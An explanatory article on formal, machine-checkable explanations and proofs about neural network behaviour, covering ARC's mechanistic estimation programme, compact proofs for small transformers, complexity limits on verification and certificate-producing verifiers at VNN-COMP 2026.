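# Machine-checkable explanations of neural networks that may be as large as the network

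## Explanations written for a machine to check

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it turns inputs into outputs. Most of them want an explanation that a person can follow. A smaller group wants a formal description of the network's structure that an algorithm can use to verify or estimate the network's behavior. They accept that this description may be as large as the network and that nobody may ever understand it.

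A neural network is a function made of many simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, or parameters, adds up the products, applies a fixed nonlinear rule and passes the results on. The symbol θ stands for all the weights together. A programmer chooses the layout of the steps (the architecture, M), and a training algorithm then gradually adjusts θ until the outputs score well on a large set of examples. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights.

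Anyone who has the network's parameters θ can compute its output for any input and inspect every intermediate number, but those computations don't show how the network behaves on inputs nobody has tried. Saying that a network is right 95 per cent of the time also requires an input distribution, which specifies how likely each input is. For example, every sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 might be equally likely.

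Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the usual aim of mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering weights into algorithms that humans can interpret. Their example is a tiny transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) that has learned to pick out the largest of four numbers. It gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. This one-sentence explanation is satisfying, but it leaves out many small irregularities in the weights.

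### The irreducibility objection

The irreducibility objection is that a network trained on something as varied as images or language may have no explanation shorter than itself. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the length of an explanation depends on what the network has to learn. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a compact way to value a position in Go, and a network that plays Go well reflects that. Everyday knowledge is even harder to compress, because so much of it consists of odd particulars that follow from no general rule, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. As of 2019, they report, researchers could not readily compress networks for ImageNet, a standard image-labelling benchmark, below about 100,000 free parameters, and even the compressed versions were meaningless to a human reader. Hendrycks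 and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, make a similar argument about current models, whose weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person could hold in mind might fill a kilobyte. If the kilobyte were enough, they reason, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They add that a compressed account loses the edge cases, which is often where the risks are.

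*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that any explanation g with lower Kolmogorov complexity than the function f it explains must disagree with f on at least one input. The Kolmogorov complexity of f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. If g agreed with f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(g) could not be less than K(f). On its own, this result is fairly weak. It compares g with the shortest program for f, which may be much shorter than the file of weights, and it leaves open whether g and f disagree on one input or on half of them.

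*The limited upside of interpretability* makes a similar claim about time instead of length: in general, the most efficient way to predict how a complex agent will behave in an environment is to run it there. A longer explanation doesn't obviously help, because an algorithm that reads the explanation still has to finish sooner than the runs it replaces.

### A claim, an explanation and an algorithm

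Lillicrap and Kording allowed that humans or other intelligent beings might find ways to reason about systems that have no compact description. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI alignment, is attempting roughly that. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) states the position most plainly. ARC expects that the mathematical structures inside neural networks will in general be too complex for humans to understand fully. It imagines an explanation written in a formal language and read by an algorithm instead of a person. The explanation could be as large as the network and "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". ARC contrasts the full, algorithmic understanding it wants with the "partial, human understanding" that is the goal of nearly all other interpretability research.

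The scheme has three parts. The claim is a precise statement about the network. The explanation, π, is a formal object that describes the network's structure; ARC also calls it advice. The algorithm takes the claim, π and θ as input and returns a verdict or a number. Since the algorithm has θ, the explanation does not have to reproduce the network's outputs, unlike the explanation g in Rao's theorem. It only has to describe whatever makes the claim easier to settle.

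*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) compares a proof verifier, or checker, with a heuristic estimator. The verifier takes a claim φ and a candidate proof π, and returns that π proves φ, that π disproves φ, or that π is not a valid proof, which leaves the question open. The estimator takes φ and a set of arguments, which may be empty, and always returns a best guess. The guess is a probability if φ is a statement, and an expected value if the question concerns a quantity. One valid proof settles a claim, but no single heuristic argument is final, so the estimator has to consider a set of them. If Alice gives a reason to think φ true and Bob gives a reason to think it false, the estimator has to combine the two.

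A proof can also provide a numerical bound. In Gross and colleagues' method, a program computes a value b from the weights, and a separate theorem guarantees that, for any weights, b never exceeds the network's true average score. *Evaluating Explanations (2025)* describes the same arrangement as a verifier that reads the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. Returning b amounts to accepting the claim "the score is at least b", with b as high as the explanation allows.

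Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, note that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, yet the checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. They conclude that an AI may write the code and the proof, but must not write the checker. Nobody then has to trust whoever wrote the proof or follow the proof's reasoning.

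Checking is weaker for heuristic estimates, because ARC does not require its estimator to verify that π describes the network truthfully. In the version that ARC regards as practical, a second algorithm builds π while the network trains, and the estimates are guaranteed to be accurate only on average over the randomness of training. An individual π could be wrong without the estimator detecting it. ARC judges explanations by the estimator's output. In *AlgZoo*, it says that an explanation of a model amounts to a mechanistic estimate of the model's loss (the error score that training reduces). A mechanistic estimate is one deduced from the structure of the weights.

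ARC asks that |π| ≤ O(|θ|), meaning that the length of the explanation π is at most some constant multiple of the network's number of parameters. An explanation within this limit is "as large as the network", or model-sized. Some limit is necessary because π could otherwise list the network's output on every input. ARC chose this one partly because it wants to learn π alongside θ with a similar amount of computation. It also thinks that an object with much more non-redundant structure than its own size would be an "outrageous coincidence", though it presents this second reason as an intuition.

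### Three kinds of claim

A worst-case claim is that no input, or no input in a stated set, makes the network do X. For example, the claim might be that changing each pixel of a given photograph of a stop sign by at most one per cent never changes the classifier's answer. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, but testing can prove it only by covering every input the claim covers.

An average-case claim concerns a score averaged over an input distribution. Gross and colleagues write the general form as

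$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\,[f(l, M(t))] \ge b$$

where t is an input, l is the right answer, D is the distribution over such pairs, f is any scoring function and b is the bound. If f gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the network's accuracy. For the four-number transformer the claim might be that it answers correctly on at least 95 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. Here random sampling is a strong competitor. A few thousand random trials would pin the accuracy down to within about a percentage point, with high confidence though without proof.

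The third kind concerns rare events, which sampling estimates poorly. Suppose, in ARC's example, that a detector labels an output catastrophic only when three conditions hold together, and that each condition holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the rate of catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results. This estimate relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

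Formally, a rare-event claim is an average-case claim about a very small probability. In this example, a guess of zero is within 10⁻¹⁸ of the true rate, so a useful estimate has to be accurate relative to the rate itself. A strong enough upper bound on the rate amounts to a worst-case claim. If the inputs are n-bit strings, all equally likely, then proving that the failure rate is below 2⁻ⁿ proves that no input fails.

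Average-case and rare-event claims are only as good as the input distribution they assume, and real inputs such as photographs and people's questions follow no simple distribution. ARC suggests putting a generative model in front of the network and treating the pair as one network with uniformly random inputs. For example, the generator might turn random bits into pictures of animals, which a classifier then labels. The claim then applies to the generated pictures, and how well it carries over to real ones depends on the generator.

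### Proofs and best guesses

A formal-proof method accepts a claim only when the argument covers every way the claim could fail. If the method is sound and its stated assumptions hold, it never accepts a false claim. However, the proof must also bound the worst-case effect of whatever the interpretation leaves out. Gross, Agrawal and their co-authors take this approach with small trained transformers. Developers of neural network verifiers take it with larger networks and narrower claims, typically about small changes to a given input.

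Heuristic methods assume that the parts of a network are related only in the ways that someone has pointed out, and compute a best guess on that basis. A newly noticed pattern can overturn the guess, however confident it looked. ARC is the main organization doing this work. In *Returning to ARC*, its returning executive director says the main focus for the following six months is techniques for finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect and address misalignment.

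The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the work on compact proofs, but its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal".

### From 2022 to 2026

The heuristic line of research began with a question about mathematics. In November 2022, Christiano and colleagues proposed to formalise a habit of number theorists, who guess that 𝔼[XY] = 𝔼[X]𝔼[Y] when they know nothing about how X and Y are related. They listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have and knew of no estimator with all six. They discussed applications to machine learning only in an appendix.

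Tegmark and Omohundro followed with a much more ambitious proposal in September 2023. Powerful AI systems would carry machine-checkable proofs that they meet specifications set by humans, and secure hardware would not run anything without such a proof. Interpretability would be used to extract the knowledge from a trained network into ordinary code. They expected that the verified systems would generally not be neural networks, whose workings they considered "far too messy" for easy formal verification. Their argument that checking a proof takes little computation also applies to proofs about networks, but their optimism about finding proofs is mostly about systems that are not neural networks.

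In a June 2024 paper, Gross and colleagues turned a human interpretation of the four-number transformer into formal lower bounds on accuracy for 151 separately trained copies. At the same time, ARC published a post that gave a heuristic explanation of the same model and proposed a way to score explanations in bits.

In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around competing with random sampling. Its conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that given a suitable explanation the size of the model, an estimate deduced from the weights can be as accurate as one obtained by sampling with the same compute. ARC says it previously had no particular benchmark for when its methods were good enough. It also began to use the term "mechanistic" instead of "heuristic".

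The first full paper on a neural network in that programme, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling (2026)*, appeared in May 2026. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the simplest kind of layered network, and "random" means that it has not been trained. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports estimates made without running the network that beat sampling when the layers are wide. The paper lists trained networks as an open problem, along with input distributions that researchers can sample from but cannot write down. It suggests that finding the relevant structure in trained networks will probably require access to the course of training as well as the finished weights.

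## Why a model-sized proof can beat checking every input

Each extra position in an input multiplies the number of possible inputs, but a network may need few extra weights, or none, to handle it. The four-number transformer has about 16.8 million possible inputs, and in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross says that running it on all of them takes a minute or a minute and a half. A fifth number would multiply the work by 64 but add only the few weights that mark the fifth position, because the transformer applies its other weights at every position. Gross likens the job for 20 numbers to training GPT-4. That is a large underestimate if the program runs every sequence, because 64²⁰ sequences would take more than 10²³ years at the same speed.

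Running only some of the inputs can still prove something about average-case performance. If the network is right on half of all inputs, running those inputs proves that its accuracy is at least 50 per cent. Proving a worst-case claim this way requires running every input. A proof that takes a few steps per weight would need far less computation, but whether one exists depends on how the weights combine.

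### Length, checking time and search time

The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Checking time is the number of steps the checker takes to accept or reject it, and search time is the work of finding it. People often call a proof "short" without saying which of these they mean.

A short proof can take a very long time to check. Some proof assistants (programs in which mathematicians write machine-checked proofs) accept "run this program and confirm that it returns true" as a single step. The brute-force proof then fits on one line, but the checker still has to run the network on every input. That proof would satisfy ARC's limit on the length of an explanation, so the limit means little without a second limit on computing time. Gross proposes either measuring checking time directly or requiring a first-order formal system, where the proof has to include each step of the computation.

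Gross calls a proof compact if it is quick to check, however long it takes to find. He doesn't count the hours that researchers spend studying the network or the computation used to train tools to analyse it. A proof can be much harder to find than to check. For example, an input on which the network fails is a complete proof that the network is unsafe. This proof is no longer than any other input and can be checked by running the network once, but finding it may take impractically long.

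### An additive scoring model

Consider a model that scores sequences of 20 symbols, with 100 possible symbols at each position. It has one weight wᵢ(a) for each position i and symbol a, which makes 2,000 weights, and it adds up the weights that the input selects:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i(x_i)$$

There are 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ possible inputs. The claim to prove is that none of them scores below some number b.

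Let mᵢ be the smallest of the 100 weights at position i. Whichever symbol stands there contributes at least mᵢ, so for every input

$$s(x) \ge m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_{20}$$

The bound is exact, because the input with the lowest-weighted symbol at each position reaches it. The sum takes one weight from each position rather than the 20 smallest weights in the whole list, because those might include several from the same position, and an input has only one symbol at each position. A certificate can consist of the 20 numbers mᵢ. The checker compares each of the 2,000 weights with the mᵢ for its position, adds up the 20 numbers and compares the total with b. Running the model on every input, at a billion inputs a second, would take about 3 × 10²³ years.

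The argument works just as well if the weights have no pattern. Suppose all 2,000 were drawn at random, so that no file much shorter than the full list could reproduce them. The function they define is almost as incompressible as the list. Describing it takes only 19 fewer numbers, because adding a constant to every weight at one position and subtracting it from every weight at another leaves all the scores unchanged. Rao's theorem does not rule out a proof here, because the proof establishes a single fact about the function instead of reproducing it.

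However, the checker can't skip any weights. If it skipped one, that weight might be minus a million, which would make the bound false. Proving the bound therefore takes about as much computation as reading the model once. So even if the irreducibility objection is entirely right about a model, a proof about all of its inputs can still take little computation.

### Adding pairwise interactions

Now let the score also depend on pairs of symbols:

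$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Twenty positions form 190 pairs, and each pair needs a table of 100 × 100 weights, so the model gains 1.9 million weights, still far fewer than the 10⁴⁰ possible inputs. The checker can still get a valid lower bound by reading every weight once and adding up the smallest entry in each table. But this bound may be far too low, because the smallest entries in different tables can require different symbols at the same position.

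For example, suppose there are only two symbols, A and B, the single-position weights are all zero, and each pair of positions contributes −1 if its symbols differ and 0 if they match. Adding the smallest table entry for each of the 190 pairs gives a bound of −190. But 20 positions can't all differ from one another with only two symbols. At most 100 pairs can differ, which happens with ten As and ten Bs, so the true minimum is −100.

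Symmetry gives the answer here because all the tables are the same. If only some pairs have the −1 table and the others contribute nothing, finding the lowest score means dividing the positions into two groups so that as many of the −1 pairs as possible have one position in each group. This is Max-Cut, an NP-hard problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a checker can verify in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

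*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that a simple neural network can encode this problem. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units compute the distance |xᵢ − xⱼ|. If a network adds up these distances over the active pairs, its maximum output is the Max-Cut value.

Approximate answers are no easier in general. *Complexity of Discrete Energy Minimization Problems* (Li, Shekhovtsov and Huber, 2016) proves that unless P = NP (every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a score within any constant factor of the minimum when the pairwise terms are arbitrary, even with only two symbols.

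Restricting the interactions can make the problem easy again. Suppose that only neighbouring positions interact, which leaves 19 tables and 190,000 pairwise weights. The certificate now lists 2,000 numbers, one for each position and symbol. The number mᵢ(a) is a lower bound on the score of the first i positions when symbol a stands at position i. The checker confirms that m₁(a) ≤ w₁(a) for each symbol, and then that

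$$m_{i+1}(b) \le m_i(a) + w_{i,i+1}(a,b) + w_{i+1}(b)$$

for each pair of neighbouring positions and each pair of symbols. If all of these inequalities hold, the smallest of the numbers m₂₀(a) is a lower bound for every input. The checker again reads each weight about once. Finding the best certificate is just as quick, with a standard method called the Viterbi algorithm.

As interactions tie more positions together, the table has to cover several positions at a time, and each further position multiplies its size by 100. When all 20 interact, the table has 10⁴⁰ entries and the method amounts to enumerating every input. The kind of interaction also matters. Li and colleagues note that, with two symbols, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the minimum however many pairs interact, provided the values of each pair's two matching combinations add up to no more than those of its two differing ones.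 They report that this is the only tractable kind of interaction if any pair may interact.

Protein designers have to solve the same problem. The positions are places in a protein, the symbols are amino acids in particular shapes, and the score is an energy to minimise. Designers often ignore pairs that lie far apart, because each contributes little. *A critical analysis of computational protein design with sparse residue interaction graphs* (Jain, Jou and colleagues, 2017) compared designs with and without such cutoffs on 136 problems, and found that commonly used cutoffs can change the best sequence, because the neglected energies add up. Its algorithm could still usually recover the true minimum by listing designs in order of their simplified energy, without skipping any, because the best design under the full energy was almost always among the first 1,000. An NP-hard problem can have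 many easy instances, but a proof about the full model still has to account for every interaction that the simplified model drops.

### Limits for neural networks in general

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, show that the question "does a violating input exist?" is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that it belongs to NP and is also NP-hard. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole list. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU unit can compute

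$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

which is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 otherwise. Adding up the results for n clauses gives n exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them. Asking whether the network can output n is therefore the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

Sälzer and Lange (*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, 2022) found and repaired gaps in this proof. One gap was that a real-valued violating input might need too many digits to write down. They instead use a certificate that lists which ReLU units are switched on. Once these are fixed, the whole network is linear, and a standard algorithm can quickly find a violating input with that pattern or rule one out. They also show that the problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer.

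So an unsafe network always has a short proof that it is unsafe, but a proof of safety has to cover every input. The question "is every input safe?" is among the hardest in coNP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a quickly checkable proof. If every safe network had a polynomial-length certificate checkable in polynomial time, the question would also belong to NP, the class for which every "yes" has such a proof, and NP would equal coNP. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it.

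If NP and coNP differ, then for any certificate format with a polynomial-time checker, some safe networks have no certificate of polynomial length, so no search could find one. ARC's model-sized limit is stricter than a polynomial limit, so those networks have no model-sized certificate either. They do have much longer proofs, which check every combination of ReLU units being on or off. Allowing longer proofs therefore helps with these networks only if the proofs may be far larger than the networks themselves.

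The additive model avoids this because it has no hidden layer. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) find the same difference between models with and without hidden layers. They fix some of a model's yes-or-no inputs and ask whether its decision stays the same whatever the others are. This problem is solvable in polynomial time for a perceptron, which adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold, but it is coNP-complete for networks with hidden ReLU layers.

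Verification can be hard even for networks with small inputs and narrow layers. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove that verification is NP-complete for networks with one real input between 0 and 1 and layers four units wide, and that the matching safety question is coNP-complete. They encode n true-or-false values in the base-4 digits of the input, using only the digits 1 and 3. A small repeated subnetwork outputs zero only close to the 2ⁿ numbers that encode a valid assignment. Networks one unit wide are easy to verify, while widths two and three remain open for arbitrary inputs.

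A program can't list every real-valued input to a ReLU network, but the network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each, so brute force means checking the regions one at a time. A network with ℓ layers, at most n units in each hidden layer and d input numbers can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, for a fixed number of layers, any algorithm that works for all networks needs time with an exponent that grows in proportion to d. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. But they also find that in input-convex networks, whose output can only curve upwards, one measure of how sharply the output responds to the input takes only polynomial time to compute.

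Counting a network's unsafe inputs is at least as hard as proving that there are none, because an exact count of zero proves the network safe. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that this counting problem is #P-complete, where #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem rather than deciding whether one exists. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) proves that counting is #P-hard even for binarised networks, which restrict their values to −1 and 1.

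Exact counting is hard even for the additive model. Barceló and colleagues show that counting the inputs a perceptron accepts is #P-complete, although finding its worst case is easy. Counting is easy when the weights are small whole numbers. If the weights in the 20-position example run from 0 to 999, no score exceeds 19,980, and about 40 million additions are enough to fill a table of how many partial inputs reach each total. For perceptrons with larger weights, an efficient algorithm can still get within any chosen percentage of the true count. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for networks with hidden layers. Random sampling, a much stronger alternative than enumeration, can still estimate the share of unsafe inputs when they are common.

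### Which networks are hard?

All of these theorems are about the worst network that someone could construct. Soltanalian tests whether the hard cases depend on precisely chosen weights by adding random noise to every weight. Even then, no verifier that always gives the right answer can run in polynomial time on average for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP quickly. This is because the gap between safe and unsafe networks in the construction grows in proportion to the number of clauses, and at the chosen noise level it outgrows the total effect of the noise. The theorem doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that it does.

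Model-sized proofs are therefore possible where a network's structure limits how its parts interact, but are not guaranteed elsewhere. Arbitrary interactions were the obstacle to such a proof, while the additive example's incompressible weights were not. The Alignment Research Center thinks the structure of large trained networks does not limit interactions enough, because a proof has to account for every way the parts might interact, including ways unrelated to the behavior in question.

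Gross is more hopeful, though he concedes that checking even simple interactions can take more work than reading the weights once. For instance, random vectors with many coordinates are almost always nearly perpendicular, so they barely interfere with one another. The obvious way to confirm this for 10,000 particular vectors of 1,000 numbers each is to take the dot product of each of the roughly 50 million pairs. That takes about 50 billion multiplications, even though the vectors contain only 10 million numbers in total, and Gross says that a much faster check would require solving open problems in computer science. He would rather change the network by choosing such vectors systematically instead of at random and by training away activity that does nothing useful. The hardness theorems don't rule this out, because they apply to methods that must work for every network, and a developer needs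 a proof only for the network it deploys.

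## Certificates from neural network verifiers

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a worst-case claim about one network. It takes the weights, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. It reports that the condition holds for every allowed input, produces an input that violates it, or runs out of time without an answer. It works without any description of what the neurons represent or what algorithm the weights implement. Verification is NP-complete, but several methods often work on small networks.

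### Pushing intervals through a layer

The simplest method replaces each number in the computation with an interval that is certain to contain it. Take a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The claim is that y always stays below 2.1. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This bound is valid but too loose to prove the claim. y could reach 4 only if both neurons output 2 at once, but the first needs x₂ = 1 to do so and the second needs x₂ = −1. The true maximum is 2. The bound is loose because the intervals record each neuron's range but not that x₂ raises one neuron while lowering the other.

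Intervals are sometimes enough to prove which class a network will choose. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy classifier with three inputs. When two inputs are fixed at 1 and the third varies between 0 and 1, the intervals put the score for class 1 between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. This proves that class 2 wins for every value of the third input in that range.

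A tighter method keeps a linear formula for each bound instead of a single number. When a ReLU's input z lies between −2 and 2, its output never rises above the straight line from 0 at z = −2 to 2 at z = 2, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 2}{2} + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 2}{2} \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3$$

Now x₂ cancels out, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. The remaining error comes from ReLUs whose input could be positive or negative. At z = 0, for example, the line allows an output of 1, but the real output is 0. A ReLU whose input is always positive or always negative adds no error, because it always copies its input or always outputs zero. In a deep network, looser bounds at one layer widen the ranges at the next, so more ReLUs there have inputs that could be positive or negative.

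The best-performing verifiers use a lot of computation on these linear bounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN as the winner. It computes the bounds on a graphics processor and tightens them by gradient ascent, which adjusts them step by step in the direction that improves the result.

### Splitting into cases

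When the bounds are too loose to prove the claim, the verifier picks an undecided neuron and considers two cases, one where the neuron is active and copies its input and one where it is inactive and outputs zero. The verifier computes new bounds for each case and splits again wherever they are still too loose. This method is called branch-and-bound.

In the example, if h₁ is inactive, then y = h₂, which is at most 2. If h₁ is active, the linear bound is still 3, so the verifier also splits on h₂. If h₂ is inactive, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2. If both are active, y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. These three cases cover every input, so the claim holds.

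A network with n undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Verifiers avoid most of them by choosing carefully which neuron to split on and by tightening the other bounds after each split, which often decides more neurons. If the network has only a few inputs, some tools also split the input ranges. Many verifiers first look for a counterexample, because finding one ends the verification.

### Recording the search as a proof

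Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a verifier reports that none exists, the user has to trust a complicated program that may have bugs and make rounding errors. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) modified a verifier called Marabou to back up such reports with proofs. They knew of no earlier verifier that did this.

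The certificate is a tree. Each branching point records a split into cases, and each leaf holds a short proof that its case contains no counterexample. At a leaf, the splits and bounds have usually reduced the question to whether some linear equations have a solution with every variable between its lower and upper limits. If they have none, Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear systems, guarantees that some weighted sum of the equations cannot hold within those limits. The leaf stores the weights of that sum as its proof.

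Take the case where both neurons are active. The verifier supposes that the claim is false, so y ≥ 2.1, and writes the network as three equations:

$$x_1 + x_2 - h_1 = 0, \qquad x_1 - x_2 - h_2 = 0, \qquad h_1 + h_2 - y = 0$$

Adding the three equations gives 2x₁ − y = 0. But x₁ is at most 1 and y is at least 2.1, so the left side is at most −0.1 and can't equal zero. The stored witness is (1, 1, 1), which means "add each equation once". Finding the right weights may take the verifier a long time, but the checker only has to multiply and add.

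Some steps depend on how ReLU works and don't follow from the equations. When h₁ is inactive, for instance, the proof needs the fact that h₂ is at most 2 because its input is at most 2. The certificate records each such step as a lemma, along with the rule that justifies it and a witness for the bound it starts from. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

A verifier may tighten its bounds thousands of times before it reaches a single leaf. Isac and colleagues avoid storing every step by keeping two vectors for each variable, one that justifies its current lower bound and one that justifies its current upper bound. With n variables and m equations, this takes on the order of n × m numbers, however many times the bounds change. The method keeps the proof at each leaf compact but does not limit the number of leaves.

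A program checks the certificate by traversing the tree. It confirms that the branches at each split cover both possibilities and that the weighted sum at each leaf is impossible.

### Checking a million leaves

Isac and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They checked four claims on each network, 180 in all, and Marabou reported that 113 of them held. The certificates for those 113 had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker accepted every leaf for 97 of the claims and rejected 77 leaves across the other 16, probably because of rounding errors. They then gave the 77 failed cases to cvc5, a slower solver that uses more reliable arithmetic. It proved in less than 20 seconds each that none of them contained a counterexample, which confirmed Marabou's conclusions even where its proofs were wrong.

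Writing the certificates added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average. This figure leaves out any speed lost because the researchers had switched off the parts of Marabou that couldn't yet produce proofs. According to the paper, checking time was shorter than solving time "by a factor of 66.5%", which could mean that checking took either a third or two-thirds as long.

The average certificate had about 12,900 leaves, and an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. But each leaf can hold a vector with one number per equation, and these networks have 300 neurons and so roughly 300 equations. If every leaf did hold such a vector, the average certificate would contain about four million numbers, roughly 300 times as many as the network has parameters. This estimate is rough because some leaves need only the name of one variable, many vector entries may be zero, and the lemmas also take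 up space. Each certificate covers only one claim about one network.

Isac and colleagues treated their checker as a program simple enough to trust. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) aimed to replace that trust with a proof about the checker. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) supplies the central part, a proof machine-checked in the theorem prover Imandra that a valid witness rules out a counterexample. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), however, the verifier Marabou could produce certificates only when it used a subset of its features.

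### The 2026 competition

Verifier developers compare their tools every year at VNN-COMP. The 2026 edition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. However, the number of parameters is not very informative without the range of inputs that a claim covers.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that one claim covers |
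|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | One photograph, with changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | One view, with camera movements as small as 0.01 millimetres |
| ViT (small images) | 68,000 to 76,000 | One image, with each pixel value changed by at most 1/255 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | Stated ranges of five aircraft measurements |
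| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | A box around reworded versions of one sentence |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every allowed state of a system with two to six variables |

The organisers set these problems, and a tool may run out of time on any of them. The ViT networks are vision transformers that their designers cut down to two or three layers to make them easier to verify. They label only about 60 per cent of images correctly. In safeNLP, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that takes this list as input. The broadest claims in the table, which cover every state of a control system, are about some of the smallest networks.

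One exception is a benchmark with networks of up to 67 million parameters, whose queries cover every point in a square. But these networks have just two inputs, and most of their weights are zero.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but a verifier may still fail to decide some claims about it. One of the competition's benchmarks grew out of an experiment on six image classifiers trained this way. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds to decide each of 60,000 claims about them, and it ran out of time on 2,994. The network with the most timeouts was a wide one that labelled 85.4 per cent of its test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that the network's label was correct and stable under tiny pixel changes for 60.3 per cent of the images, and it timed out on 14.3 per cent. A narrower network was slightly less accurate, at 83.5 per cent, but the verifier proved the same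 for 66.0 per cent of the images and timed out less than half as often.

The competition requires a counterexample when a tool reports a violation, but it doesn't require a certificate when a tool reports that a claim holds. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a mistaken "holds" gets full marks if no other tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which came twelfth, reports that some claims hold on the basis of sampled inputs, and its developer says openly that these answers are unsound. To catch such mistakes, the organisers include some problems with known answers and others with counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find.

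Certificates would be especially useful for the second-placed tool, vibecheck, which its developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, and describe as "vibe-coded". Its high placing is good evidence that it works, but doesn't show that any particular "holds" answer is correct. If vibecheck wrote certificates, a small trusted checker could check each such answer, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal.

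### Explanations a hundred times the size of the network

Verifiers can also produce something closer to an explanation of a particular answer. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, start from one input, such as a picture of a handwritten 4. They give a logical solver two statements that can't both be true: the input is exactly this picture, and the network labels it as something other than 4. From the solver's proof of the contradiction, they extract a formula that puts a weaker condition on the input but still guarantees the label 4.

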